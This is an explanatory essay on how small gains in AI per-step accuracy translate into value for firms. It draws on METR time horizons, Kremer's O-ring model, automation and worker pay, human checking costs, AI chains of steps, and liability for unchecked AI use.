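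If each step takes 12 minutes and the risk is constant, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to 135 steps and an error rate of about 0.5% per step. The upgrade in the running example doubles the horizon, which takes less than four months at the current pace. If the trend continued, the 99% horizon would reach any given length later than the 50% horizon, by about 22 months under constant risk and about three years with k = 0.6.

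The update also included work that calls for judgment, where the results were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers scored new AI tests that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the compounding formula is of little help with such work because people can only use it if they can tell whether each step is right.

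### How far to trust the horizons

The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Including failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because an average of successful times leaves out the people who found the task hardest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

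An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but it could matter more than the upgrade to the firm with the 10-hour job. A reported horizon of 14 hours might really be 6 or 32 hours, so the firm couldn't tell whether the model has an even chance of finishing. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias in the trend that the available data can't test. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and growth would probably look slower than it is.

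Another objection is that the tasks are too unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people using the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with automatic scoring favor clear-cut tasks over messy ones, and cites data from OpenAI and Google that imply much shorter horizons on work inside those companies. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its tasks involved no interaction with other agents and put little pressure on resources. The relation between task length and difficulty may not hold for other tasks either. Nguyen and Fithian cite one study that found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and METR found the same for questions about videos.

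Given these objections, the published horizons are a poor substitute for a trial on the firm's own jobs. The trial should include full-length jobs, because results on short jobs leave the success rate on long ones uncertain. Suppose the older model completes 82% of the firm's 10-step jobs. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, it would complete 36% of the 50-step jobs, but with k = 0.6 it would complete 59%. That gap is almost as large as the gap between the two models.

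## Testing whether every step must go well

Multiplying the success rates of 50 steps makes sense only if a mistake on any step spoils the job. If clients pay only for flawless jobs, a rise from 98% to 99% per step raises the share of jobs they pay for from 36.4% to 60.5%, a 66% increase. If clients instead pay for each correct step, the same improvement raises the value of an average job by 1%. A firm has to find out how much damage one mistake does before it relies on the 66% figure.

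### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer named his O-ring model after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because its O-rings malfunctioned in cold weather. Kremer also writes that clothes with slight imperfections sell at half price, and that a company can fail because of bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

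In Kremer's model, making a product takes *n* steps (he calls them tasks), with one worker on each. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after that worker has done the step. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins the product 5% of the time, or someone who always knocks 5% off its value. Expected output is

y = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

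where k is capital, α is capital's share of income, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone worked perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, halving the quality of two steps, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%.

How finely one divides the work makes little difference. In Kremer's example, one can count a waiter's work as a single step with a *q* of 0.97, or as three steps (the order, the food and the bill) with a *q* of about 0.99 each, which multiply to the same 0.97.

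The formula also rules out replacing quality with quantity within one product. In many economic models, a firm can hire two workers who are each half as productive in place of one good one. Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks cannot replace one good one. Repeating the whole process only gives the firm more products of the same average quality. Similarly, running the older AI model on twice as many jobs doubles both the number of flawless jobs and the number of spoiled ones.

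### General and narrow gains

The 66% increase requires the new AI model to be better at all 50 steps. If its success rate rises from 98% to 99% on only one step, the share of flawless jobs rises from 36.4% to 36.8%, a relative increase of 1%. Even a perfect score on that step would raise the share by only 2%. If the model improves from 98% to 99% on 25 steps, the share rises to 46.9%, a relative increase of 29%.

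Each improvement makes the others more valuable. In a 50-step job where every step must go right, if the other 49 steps each go right 98% of the time, raising the remaining step's success rate by one percentage point adds 0.37 points to the success rate of the job. If the others each go right 99% of the time, it adds 0.61 points. A firm that tests an improvement on one step in isolation will therefore undervalue it if the other steps are about to improve too.

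A narrow gain can still be large if it repairs a weak step. Suppose the older model gets 49 of the steps right 99% of the time but the remaining one only 49% of the time. Its average is still 98%. If its successor scores 99% on every step, the average rises to 99%, exactly as in the original example, but the share of flawless jobs doubles, from 30% to 61%. A test that reports only average accuracy would give the same pair of scores in both cases. The firm needs the scores for each kind of step, and it needs to know which of them its job uses. (A step that stays weak has the opposite effect and holds back the value of every other gain.)

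### Why good workers end up together

When the chances of success at each step multiply, good workers also tend to end up together. Suppose a product takes two stex, and of four available workers, two get their step right 90% of the time and two get it right 60% of the time. If one firm hires both good workers and another hires both weak ones, their chances of success are 81% and 36%, so if each attempts one product, they make 1.17 good ones between them on average. If each firm hires one good worker and one weak one, both have a 54% chance, and the average is 1.08. A firm that already has one good worker gains more from hiring a second than a firm with a weak worker would, so it outbids that firm.

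Kremer shows that in a competitive market this leads each firm to hire workers of equal skill. Wages then rise much faster than skill. If capital moves to where it earns most, a worker's wage is proportional to *q* raised to the power n/(1 − α). For a product with 50 steps and no capital, someone with a *q* of 0.99 earns 66% more than someone with a *q* of 0.98. If a third of income goes to capital, the exponent is 75 and the better worker earns more than twice as much, because firms also give better workers more capital to use. Most of the difference comes from working alongside better colleagues. Replacing one worker in a team whose members all have a *q* of 0.98 with someone whose *q* is 0.99 raises the team's output by only 1%.

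The same logic applies to firms that buy AI. Suppose people still do part of a job, and get their part right 90% of the time at one firm and 45% of the time at another. If an upgrade improves the AI's part, the first firm gains twice as many correctly completed jobs as the second. If Kremer's assumptions hold, the firms that already work most reliably should be willing to pay the most for a slightly better model.

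Kremer supports the model with broad facts about economies. Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, and rich countries specialize in complicated products such as aircraft. He also cites a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills, in which one New England worker did the work of 1.5 British workers or nearly six Indian ones on the same equipment. In a process with 50 steps, a difference of less than 4% in quality per step would produce a sixfold gap.

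These facts fit Kremer's mechanism, but none of them isolates it, and he accepts that each could have several causes. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss some alternatives in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors. A bank might pay its secretaries well because it shares profits or because large gaps in pay seem unfair. The best basketball players are also spread across teams, whereas the simplest version of the model predicts that they would all play for one. Benzell and Fradkin ended up fairly confident that Kremer's mechanism is a major force within firms, but much less confident that it is the main reason some countries are richer than others.

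### When a machine takes over some of the steps

In Kremer's model, each worker does one step. Gans and Goldfarb apply his multiplication to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several steps. If a machine takes over one step, the worker can spend more time on each of the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism.

Imas and his co-author set out the algebra. A worker has *h* hours for *n* steps, and the quality of each step is *a* times the hours spent on it. Without machines, it is best to divide the time evenly, which gives an output of

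(ah/n)ⁿ.

If machines of quality θ (the Greek letter theta) take over *k* of the steps, the worker divides the same hours among the remaining n − k, and output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a job has three steps, output is the product of their qualities, and the quality of each step equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Working alone, she spends a third of the day on each step, so output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.0370. If a free machine with a quality of 0.15 takes over one step, she can spend half the day on each of the other two, and output rises to 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375. The machine is worth adopting even though it does the step less than half as well as she did. The break-even quality is 4/27, or about 0.148. With 50 steps, a free machine would break even at about 37% of the worker's quality on the step it takes over.

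Comparing the worker with the machine on one step would give the wrong answer, because it leaves out what she does with the time she saves.

The picture changes again when machines cost money. Suppose a perfect product is worth $1,000, the worker completes one product a day, and a machine costs $100 a day for each step it does. Alone, she produces $37 of value a day on average. With machines of quality 0.50, the possibilities are:

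- One machine raises the value to $125. After its cost, $25 is left, which is less than the $37 she produced alone.
- Two machines raise the value to $250, because she can spend the whole day on the last step. After their cost, $50 is left.

So the firm should rent two machines or none. The machines are identical, but the first adds $88 of value and the second adds $125. This is what Gans and Goldfarb mean when they say that automating one task changes the return to automating others, and that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles. Demirer and colleagues also find that firms automate steps in groups, but in their model this depends on which steps are next to each other in the work.

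In this example, the firm starts using the machines when their quality passes 0.487. An improvement from 0.46 to 0.48 is worth nothing to the firm, while one from 0.50 to 0.52 is worth $20 a day. At the threshold, total output jumps from $37 to $237, but the firm is no better off because the extra $200 pays for the machines. Measuring only output would therefore greatly overestimate how much the firm gains from the small improvement that takes quality past the threshold.

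### What happens to the worker's pay

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labor income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because better machines multiply the value of the steps people still do. In the same example, the worker's pay can rise only to what the firm earns with her, after paying for machines, minus what it could earn without her.

| Quality of the machines | Machines used alongside the worker | Most the firm would pay her per day |
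| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.48 | 0 | $37 |
| 0.50 | 2 | $50 |
| 0.67 | 2 | $248 |
| 0.80 | 2 | $228 |
| 0.90 | 2 | $181 |
| 1.00 | 2 | $100 |

Up to a quality of about 0.67, three machines alone would not cover their cost, so the firm needs the worker. The firm starts renting machines at 0.487, and from there to 0.67 every improvement makes her more valuable. Above 0.67, the firm could manage without her, and further improvements reduce her value to it. When the machines are perfect, she saves the firm only the $100 it would spend on a third machine. Joshua Gans makes a similar point without the arithmetic in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for a general audience, where he says the effect on pay becomes less predictable once full automation is a credible option.

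Actual pay could be well below these amounts, because it depends on what other employers offer and because the price of the product may fall if every firm rents the same machines. The number of jobs also depends on demand. In an example from Imas and his co-author, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm needs one worker. If lower prices lead customers to buy far more, the firm may hire more workers.

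Evidence on pay after earlier automation fits several explanations. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations in which computers took over routine work. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment rose 175%. The focus mechanism could account for the accounting clerks' higher pay, but Autor and Thompson emphasize expertise. In their account, pay rises when software takes over the routine part of a job, because fewer people can do the harder work that remains, and falls when software takes over the expert part, because more people qualify.

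### Whether people can use the time they save

The three-step example assumes that doubling the time spent on a step doubles its quality, which can't hold for long if quality is a probability. Suppose AI takes over 40 steps of the 50-step job, and the worker already gets each of the other ten right 99% of the time. She now has five times as long for each, but even perfect work on all ten would raise the job's success rate by only 11%. The focus mechanism matters most where a lack of time makes people's work worse, as when a lawyer has to rush the strategy for a case because reviewing documents took all week.

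Benzell doubts that workers can move their effort so freely. If height stopped mattering in basketball, he says, tall players couldn't convert their height into agility. Goldfarb disagrees, arguing in Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines* that workers can shift their attention to the tasks machines cannot yet do. His reply works for attention, which his model covers, but not for skills or talents that a worker lacks.

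Workers may also use the time they save for something else. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which the correlation between the time people saved with generative AI and the change in their output was 0.008, or practically zero. This is evidence against the assumption that saved time automatically goes into producing more. It is weaker evidence about quality, because someone who writes the same number of reports but better ones might not report any change in output.

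The effect of automating a step also depends on whether people learn from doing it. A programmer who stops writing simple code, for example, may get worse at spotting errors in complicated code. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, considers groups of tasks in which practice at one makes a person better at the rest. Automating the first few tasks in a group adds little or no output, because people keep doing some of them to stay good at the tasks that machines can't do. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because it then makes sense to adopt the automation fully.

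### Finding out what a mistake costs

A firm can estimate how much value a mistake removes by comparing what clients paid for past jobs with no mistakes and for jobs with one, after subtracting refunds and the cost of repairs. Kremer's *q* combines that loss with the mistake rate. If the older model makes a mistake on 2% of steps and each mistake removes half of the job's remaining value, then *q* is 0.99 per step. The table applies this to the 50-step job.

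| Value lost through one mistake | Average value kept, older model | Average value kept, newer model | Increase from the upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 36.4% | 60.5% | 66% |
| Half | 60.5% | 77.8% | 29% |
| A tenth | 90.5% | 95.1% | 5% |
| A fiftieth | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1% |

The figures also fall if mistakes on some steps do no harm. If a mistake ruins the job on only 10 of the 50 steps, the upgrade raises success by 11%.

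When there are no good records, other signs can help. Benzell gives the example of a chip factory, where perhaps a thousand steps have to go exactly right to make chips worth billions of dollars. Kremer's model also suggests looking at how a firm hires. A builder who interviews many bricklayers to find one as good as the carpenters and plumbers probably can't make up for bad bricklaying by hiring more people. For the focus mechanism, Gans suggests asking whether workers can use the time AI frees up to do the remaining tasks better.

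### Work that tolerates or repairs mistakes

Much work doesn't fit the strict model. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones divides the economy into O-ring jobs, where skills reinforce each other as in Kremer's model, and "foolproof" jobs, where two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. He uses this division to explain why differences in skill go with modest wage differences within a country but enormous productivity differences between countries. In foolproof work, a slightly better AI model would be worth only slightly more, and a firm might do better to buy more of a cheaper one.

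Even when the finished job must be flawless, the firm may be able to fix mistakes in it. Suppose that an AI model keeps working until it has completed one flawless 50-step job, and that checking costs nothing.

- If the firm discovers mistakes only at the end and starts again each time, the older model needs 137 steps on average and the newer one 83. The upgrade saves 40%.
- If the firm spots each mistake immediately but has to start the job again, the averages are 87 and 65, a saving of 25%.
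- If it can redo just the wrong step, they are 51.0 and 50.5, a saving of 1%.

The client requires all 50 steps to go well in each of these cases, but a small gain is valuable only if mistakes are also hard to find or hard to undo.

Kremer anticipated part of this objection. In one version of his model, workers can catch mistakes between stages and stop work on a spoiled product. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of the figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. The most skilled workers take the last stages, because a mistake there destroys all the earlier work. For AI, a narrow gain on a late step can therefore be worth more than the same gain on an early one, if nobody can undo the damage from a late mistake.

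Kremer also considers backups, such as a second pilot who can take over if the first fails. Backups make high quality on each step less important. If the older AI model could make a second, independent attempt at every failed step, its failure rate per step would drop from 2% to 0.04%, and it would finish 98% of the 50-step jobs, far more than the newer model does with one attempt. In Kremer's basic model, quantity can't replace quality in this way. But retrying failed steps requires a reliable way to detect failures. Nguyen and Fithian also found that an AI model's repeated attempts usually all succeed or all fail, so a second attempt would probably help much less than this calculation suggests.

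How output responds to the combined quality of all the steps also matters. Kremer shows that skills can be complements, so that firms still put good workers together, even when output has decreasing returns to the skill of the whole workforce. With decreasing returns, small differences in skill produce even smaller differences in output, and the 66% increase would shrink to less than about 1%. He calls whether returns are increasing or decreasing "an empirical question" and expects the answer to differ by industry, but his 1993 paper does not estimate it for any industry.

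Firms can also reorganize work to avoid weak links. Benzell argues that this becomes easier with time and at larger scales. For example, the space shuttle was once the only American way to carry people into orbit, but now there are several, each with different weak points. Benzell and Fradkin think Kremer's model describes individual workers much better than whole economies, where customers and firms have more substitutes available. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, studies how firms redraw the boundaries between jobs. He finds that a small technical improvement can noticeably change what a job consists of, but redrawing the job saves very little unless the number of separate jobs changes. Gans accepts that tasks can be substitutes as well as complements, and that no single model fits every setting.

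Better AI may also make work less tolerant of mistakes. In Kremer's model, firms choose how complicated a product to make, and those with better workers choose products with more steps. Suppose the value of a flawless product, per step, grows with the square root of the number of steps. At 98% accuracy, the best product has about 25 steps, and at 99% it has about 50. About 61% of the products are flawless in both cases, so counting only spoiled products would show no improvement. Yet the upgrade raises the value per step by about 42%, compared with 29% if the firm had kept making the 25-step product.

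## Counting the cost of checking and finding when work is reorganized

A firm that delivers only flawless jobs has to find out which of the AI's jobs are flawless, and that takes someone's time. If the check turns up a mistake, the AI does the job again and the person checks again. Let *c* be the time one check takes, *P* the chance that the AI completes the job without a mistake, and *T* the human time the firm should expect to spend per finished job. The person always spends *c* on the first check, and with probability 1 − P is then back where she started, so

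T = c + (1 − P)T, which gives T = c / P.

The formula includes the time spent writing the request in the checking time and counts the AI's own work as zero. It also assumes that the check is never wrong and that every attempt has the same chance of success.

In the 50-step job, the older model succeeds 36.4% of the time and the newer one 60.5%. A person could do the whole job by hand in 10 hours, so the firm uses AI only if using it takes less human time.

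| Time for one check | Human time per job, older model | Human time per job, newer model | Hours the upgrade saves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 hours | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 3.6 hours | 9.9 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 hours | 13.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 hours | 19.2 | 11.6 | 0 |

With a 5-hour check, only the newer model is better than doing the job by hand, but the upgrade saves less than it does with a 2-hour check. The upgrade saves the most for a firm that found the older model only just worth using.

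AI is worth using when one check takes less than P times the manual time, which is 3.6 hours for the older model and 6.1 for the newer one. A firm should therefore measure its checking time as carefully as the AI's error rate. Cutting a 2-hour check to one hour would reduce the time per job to 2.7 hours with the older model, compared with 3.3 hours if the firm upgraded to the newer model and kept the 2-hour check.

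### When retries keep failing

The assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success is doubtful, since Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI model's repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail. Suppose the newer model completes half of the firm's jobs 90% of the time and the other half 31% of the time, which still averages 60.5%. If each check takes 5 hours, the easy jobs take 5.6 hours each and the hard ones 16.1, for an average of 10.8. A firm that always retries would therefore do better without AI.

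The firm could instead let the AI try once and do the job by hand if the check fails. This takes 5 hours, plus another 10 in the 39.5% of cases that fail, or just under 9 hours on average. That average doesn't depend on whether retries would have worked. With the older model, the same rule would take 11.4 hours, longer than the 10 hours needed to do the job by hand. So the upgrade still makes the AI worth using, but it saves about one hour per job instead of 1.7. If the firm could identify the hard jobs in advance, it would give the AI only the easy ones and average 7.8 hours.

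### When nobody notices the failure

Some failures reach the client. Suppose a firm doesn't check the AI's work at all, and each failure costs three times what a success is worth. If P is the probability that the AI succeeds, the firm breaks even when P = 3(1 − P), or 75%, and gains only above that. In general, if a failure costs *L* times the value of a success, P has to exceed *L*/(1 + *L*).

Neither model comes close to 75% on the 50-step job, so without checking, the upgrade is worth nothing to this firm. A model would need an error rate below 0.6% per step to reach 75%. The upgrade does matter on shorter jobs, because the older model stays above 75% on jobs of up to 14 steps and the newer one on jobs of up to 28.

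A check that misses some failures falls between these cases. If the checker catches 90% of failed jobs, 15% of the jobs the firm accepts from the older model are bad, compared with 6% from the newer one. Better AI therefore reduces both the number of failures the checker sees and the number it misses.

### Chains of steps

So far, the firm has given AI either the whole job or none of it. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm chooses one of three ways to do each step. A person does a *manual* step without AI. In an *augmented* step, AI does the work and a person checks it, retrying until it is right. In an *automated* step, AI does the work and passes it to the next AI step without a person checking it.

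A run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one is an *AI chain*. The data scientist who lets AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and who then checks only the draft, is using a chain of three steps. The human time it takes is

time for one check of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where each *q* is the AI's chance of getting that step right. This is c/P again, with Kremer's multiplication in the denominator. The firm divides its sequence of steps into manual steps and chains so as to minimize total human time.

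The result can differ from giving each step to whoever does it better. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps in a row. The step times have no units, but one can read them as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One check | AI's chance of success | AI plus checking, on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

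If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. AI is bad at the second step, and a person can do it in about half the time that AI with checking would take. But giving that step to a person would break the chain, and someone would then have to do or check the first step separately, which takes 25 minutes either way. Letting AI fail repeatedly at the second step therefore takes less time overall.

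The example depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that a retry can succeed after a failed attempt. The chain succeeds only 26% of the time, so it needs nearly four attempts on average. If a second attempt never worked, the firm would try once and then fall back on the 35.4-minute arrangement. The average would then be about 30 minutes, and most of the saving would disappear.

The other assumption is that checking the last step is enough. The person spends 4 minutes checking the final output, and this is supposed to establish that the first step also went well, though checking that step directly would take 25 minutes. The assumption may be realistic for code that either runs or doesn't, but it is less realistic for a report, which can read well even if it is based on the wrong data. Demirer and colleagues note that one could add time for checking every step in the chain without changing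 the logic, provided that checking a step takes less time than doing it separately. In this example, the chain takes longer than the 35.4-minute arrangement if properly checking all three steps takes more than about 9 minutes.

### Where the returns jump

A better model raises every *q*, and at some point a different division of the work becomes cheapest. Demirer and colleagues call such a point a *reorganization threshold*. They write the AI's chance of success on a step as αᵈ, where α is the AI's general quality, between 0 and 1, and *d* is the step's difficulty for AI.

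They trace the effect with the second and third steps from the table, keeping the same times but giving the hard step a difficulty of 11 and the easy one a difficulty of 1. When the AI's quality, α, is below 0.50, a person does both steps, which takes 14 minutes. From 0.50 to about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it, which brings the total to 6 + 4/α minutes. Above that, AI does both steps as a chain, which takes 4/α¹² minutes.

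| Rise in AI quality | Human time before | Human time after | Minutes saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

Returns diminish between thresholds, because a fixed set of steps has fewer and fewer failures left to remove, and jump at a threshold. The saving per unit of quality goes from 0 to 16.0 at the first threshold, declines to 4.7, and rises to 134.1 at the second, where the AI's quality starts to count for both steps at once. Demirer and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in their model, except in rare cases where the two cost curves only just touch at a threshold. In those cases returns don't jump, but they don't fall either. The second jump doesn't have to be the larger one.

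As with the rented machines, crossing a threshold saves nothing in itself but makes the *next* improvement worth more. It may also change the person's day a great deal. Just below 0.92, she spends 6 of her 10.3 minutes doing the hard step herself, while just above it she spends all of them prompting and checking.

The 50-step job can have a threshold too. Suppose a checker needs an hour to get familiar with the material and then 1.2 minutes per step. Checking all 50 steps at the end takes 2 hours, as before, while checking 25 steps takes 1.5 hours. The firm can check everything once at the end, or check each half separately so that a mistake in one half doesn't force the AI to redo the other.

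| When the firm checks | Hours per job, older model | Hours per job, newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only at the end | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Halfway and at the end | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The firm should check twice with the older model and once with the newer one. One check becomes better than two when accuracy passes about 98.4% per step. Another tenth of a percentage point saves 7 minutes per job just below that threshold and 14 minutes just above it. If the firm tried the newer model but kept the halfway check, it would save 1.1 hours instead of the 1.7 it could save by dropping that check. A trial that puts a new model into the old routine can therefore miss a substantial part of the model's value.

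To find its thresholds, a firm needs to know how long each step takes by hand, how long it takes to check, and how often AI gets it right. A 50-step job allows about 6 × 10²⁰ arrangements, but the firm doesn't need to try them all. Demirer and colleagues show that it can find the cheapest way to do the first step, then the first two, and so on, reusing each result, which takes about 1,300 comparisons. The firm can run the calculation with the older model's success rates and again with the newer one's to see whether the upgrade changes the arrangement, though obtaining the inputs is harder than running it.

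Demirer and colleagues offer the thresholds as one explanation for the *productivity J-curve*, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. Steam engines, electricity and computers each brought only modest gains at first, and large ones after firms had reorganized production around them. The model produces a long flat stretch followed by a steep one, but it lacks the J-curve's initial dip. Firms in the model reorganize instantly and for free, so better AI never makes things worse. To produce the dip, the model would have to include the cost of retraining people and rebuilding routines before the benefits arrive.

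### Why the order of the steps matters

AI can chain steps only if they are adjacent, so two jobs with the same steps can gain different amounts from AI. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well (each takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 to check, with a 70% success rate) and two that it does badly (each takes 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 to check, with a 30% success rate). If good and bad steps alternate, using AI saves no time, and the job takes 28 minutes by hand. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check. Both succeed 49% of the time, so they take an average of 6/0.49 = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the whole job takes 24.2 minutes.

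The order of the steps also determines when a small gain in AI capability starts to save time. AI becomes worth using on a good step once it succeeds 75% of the time in the alternating job, but only 61% of the time in the clustered job. Improving the success rate from 70% to 74% would therefore save 1.3 minutes in the clustered job and no time in the alternating job.

To measure how scattered the AI-suited steps are, Demirer and colleagues define a *fragmentation index*. They imagine someone who can foresee which steps AI will get right the first time. This person pays for one check per unbroken run of successes and does each remaining step in whichever way is cheaper. The index is the average cost of this plan. If every check takes one unit of time and no step takes less than that by hand, the only part of the index that depends on the order is

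− (q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₘ₋₁qₘ),

so costs fall when reliable steps are neighbors. With two steps at 90% and two at 10%, clustering the reliable ones lowers the index by 0.64 checks compared with alternating them. The index is a rough guide, since Demirer and colleagues prove only that it lies between a quarter of the true minimum cost and one and a quarter times that cost.

### Redrawing jobs

In the long-run version of the model, a firm can also change which steps belong to which person's job. In this version, a worker's hourly pay rises with all the skills her job requires, and she earns the same rate even during simple tasks. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who is paid a professor's rate while wiping the board. The university could hire someone cheaper to do it, but interrupting the lecture to hand over the task would cost more than it saves. Firms therefore weigh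 the savings from splitting jobs, which avoids paying for idle skills, against the cost of extra hand-offs.

In one example, the first of three tasks requires 3 units of skill and takes 1 unit of time, plus another 3 units of time to hand over. Hiring three specialists costs 18.5, while giving the first two tasks to one worker brings the total down to 18. Now suppose AI takes over the first task, and the person who checks it needs only 1 unit of skill, with all times unchanged. Three specialists would then cost 10.5 and combining the first two tasks would cost 11, so the firm should split the job. Splitting becomes the cheaper option once the skill required for the first task falls below 2.

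AI could equally push firms toward broader jobs, because a broad job costs less to staff when some of its tasks need little skill. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

### What the data show about chains

Demirer and colleagues tested whether people already use AI as the model predicts. They took 872 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 work activities, and used earlier human ratings of which activities AI could speed up. Their data on where people actually use AI came from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the AI model Claude to O*NET activities. O*NET doesn't record the order of activities, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, arrange each occupation's activities in a plausible sequence.

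Demirer and colleagues also used a catalog of business processes in which practitioners had written down the steps in order. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The catalog has no information about AI, so they copied it from the O*NET activity with the most similar wording. Only 15% of the steps had a close enough match, and they counted the rest as not done by AI.

Steps done by AI tend to come in runs. The average run in the O*NET data is 1.45 steps, longer than it would be in a random order. In the business processes it is 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 in a random order. Both observed averages are close to 1, so most AI steps still stand alone.

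AI is also 11 percentage points more likely to do a step if it does the one just before or after, a large difference given that AI does only 13% of activities overall. The difference shrinks to between 4 and 6 points when comparing steps within the same group of occupations or the same type of activity. In these narrower comparisons, whether AI does a step two places away makes no clear difference.

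The evidence on scattering is weaker. In the business processes, one standard deviation more scattering is associated with a share of AI steps that is 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. But that estimate depends on how closely the wording had to match. With no adjustment for the type of process, it was −0.63 at one cutoff and −0.11 at a slightly stricter one, though it was negative at all eleven cutoffs tested. The O*NET data show no detectable effect. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues reported that occupations with scattered steps had a substantially lower share of AI steps. The October version withdraws that finding for occupations and keeps it for a narrower set of processes.

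Relying on GPT-5-mini to order the activities is an obvious weakness. A language model might place activities next to each other because they concern similar subjects. AI tends to perform similarly on similar activities, so runs of AI steps could appear even if nobody works in that order. Demirer and colleagues tested the method on 345 processes with a known order. GPT-5-mini put 70% of neighboring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and reproduced the full order for 24% of the processes. These results show real but limited skill, and they measure whether the model can tell which step comes first more than whether it can tell which steps are neighbors. The business processes don't rely on an invented order, but neighboring steps with similar wording can match the same O*NET activity and so receive the same label.

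Demirer and colleagues say they found associations, not causal effects. Their data also don't include checking times, retries or changes in AI quality, so the thresholds remain a theoretical result. A conversation with Claude about two neighboring activities doesn't show that anyone handed over both at once and checked only the second.

### Checking as the scarce input

In this model, better AI reduces the time people spend checking each finished job, because fewer attempts fail. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more pessimistic. They expect the cost of having AI do a task to keep falling as computing power and data grow, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. They write the cost of checking as

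wage × time until the truth comes out / experience of the checker.

The middle term ranges from milliseconds for a program that fails to compile to years for an investment in a new company. A checker doesn't have to spend those years waiting, but Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole period because the checker is responsible for the outcome throughout. This makes slow feedback look very expensive, and they don't estimate the formula from data.

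Catalini and colleagues then compare the cost of using AI and the cost of checking its work with what a firm will pay. If the firm can afford both, it can use AI safely. If AI is cheap but checking costs more than the firm's budget for it, the task falls into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms may use AI without checking. Better AI moves tasks into both groups but doesn't make any of them easier to check, because in this model the cost of a check doesn't depend on how good the AI is. This is the main disagreement with Demirer and colleagues, and the answer probably depends on the kind of work. A lower failure rate saves checking time when a check reliably sorts good output from bad, but not when nobody can tell the difference for years.

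Catalini and colleagues also argue that unchecked use can be profitable for a firm while harming others. A small gain in capability could cause this in the 50-step job. Suppose again that a failure does damage worth three times the value of a success, but the firm bears only a third of that damage. The firm now breaks even at a success rate of 50% instead of 75%, so it would use the newer model unchecked but not the older one. On average, the firm would gain 21% of the value of a success per job, while society as a whole, including the firm, would lose 58%. Unless the firm has to pay for the rest of the damage, unchecked use would make society worse off until models succeed more than 75% of the time. Catalini and colleagues therefore favor stricter liability, which would give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

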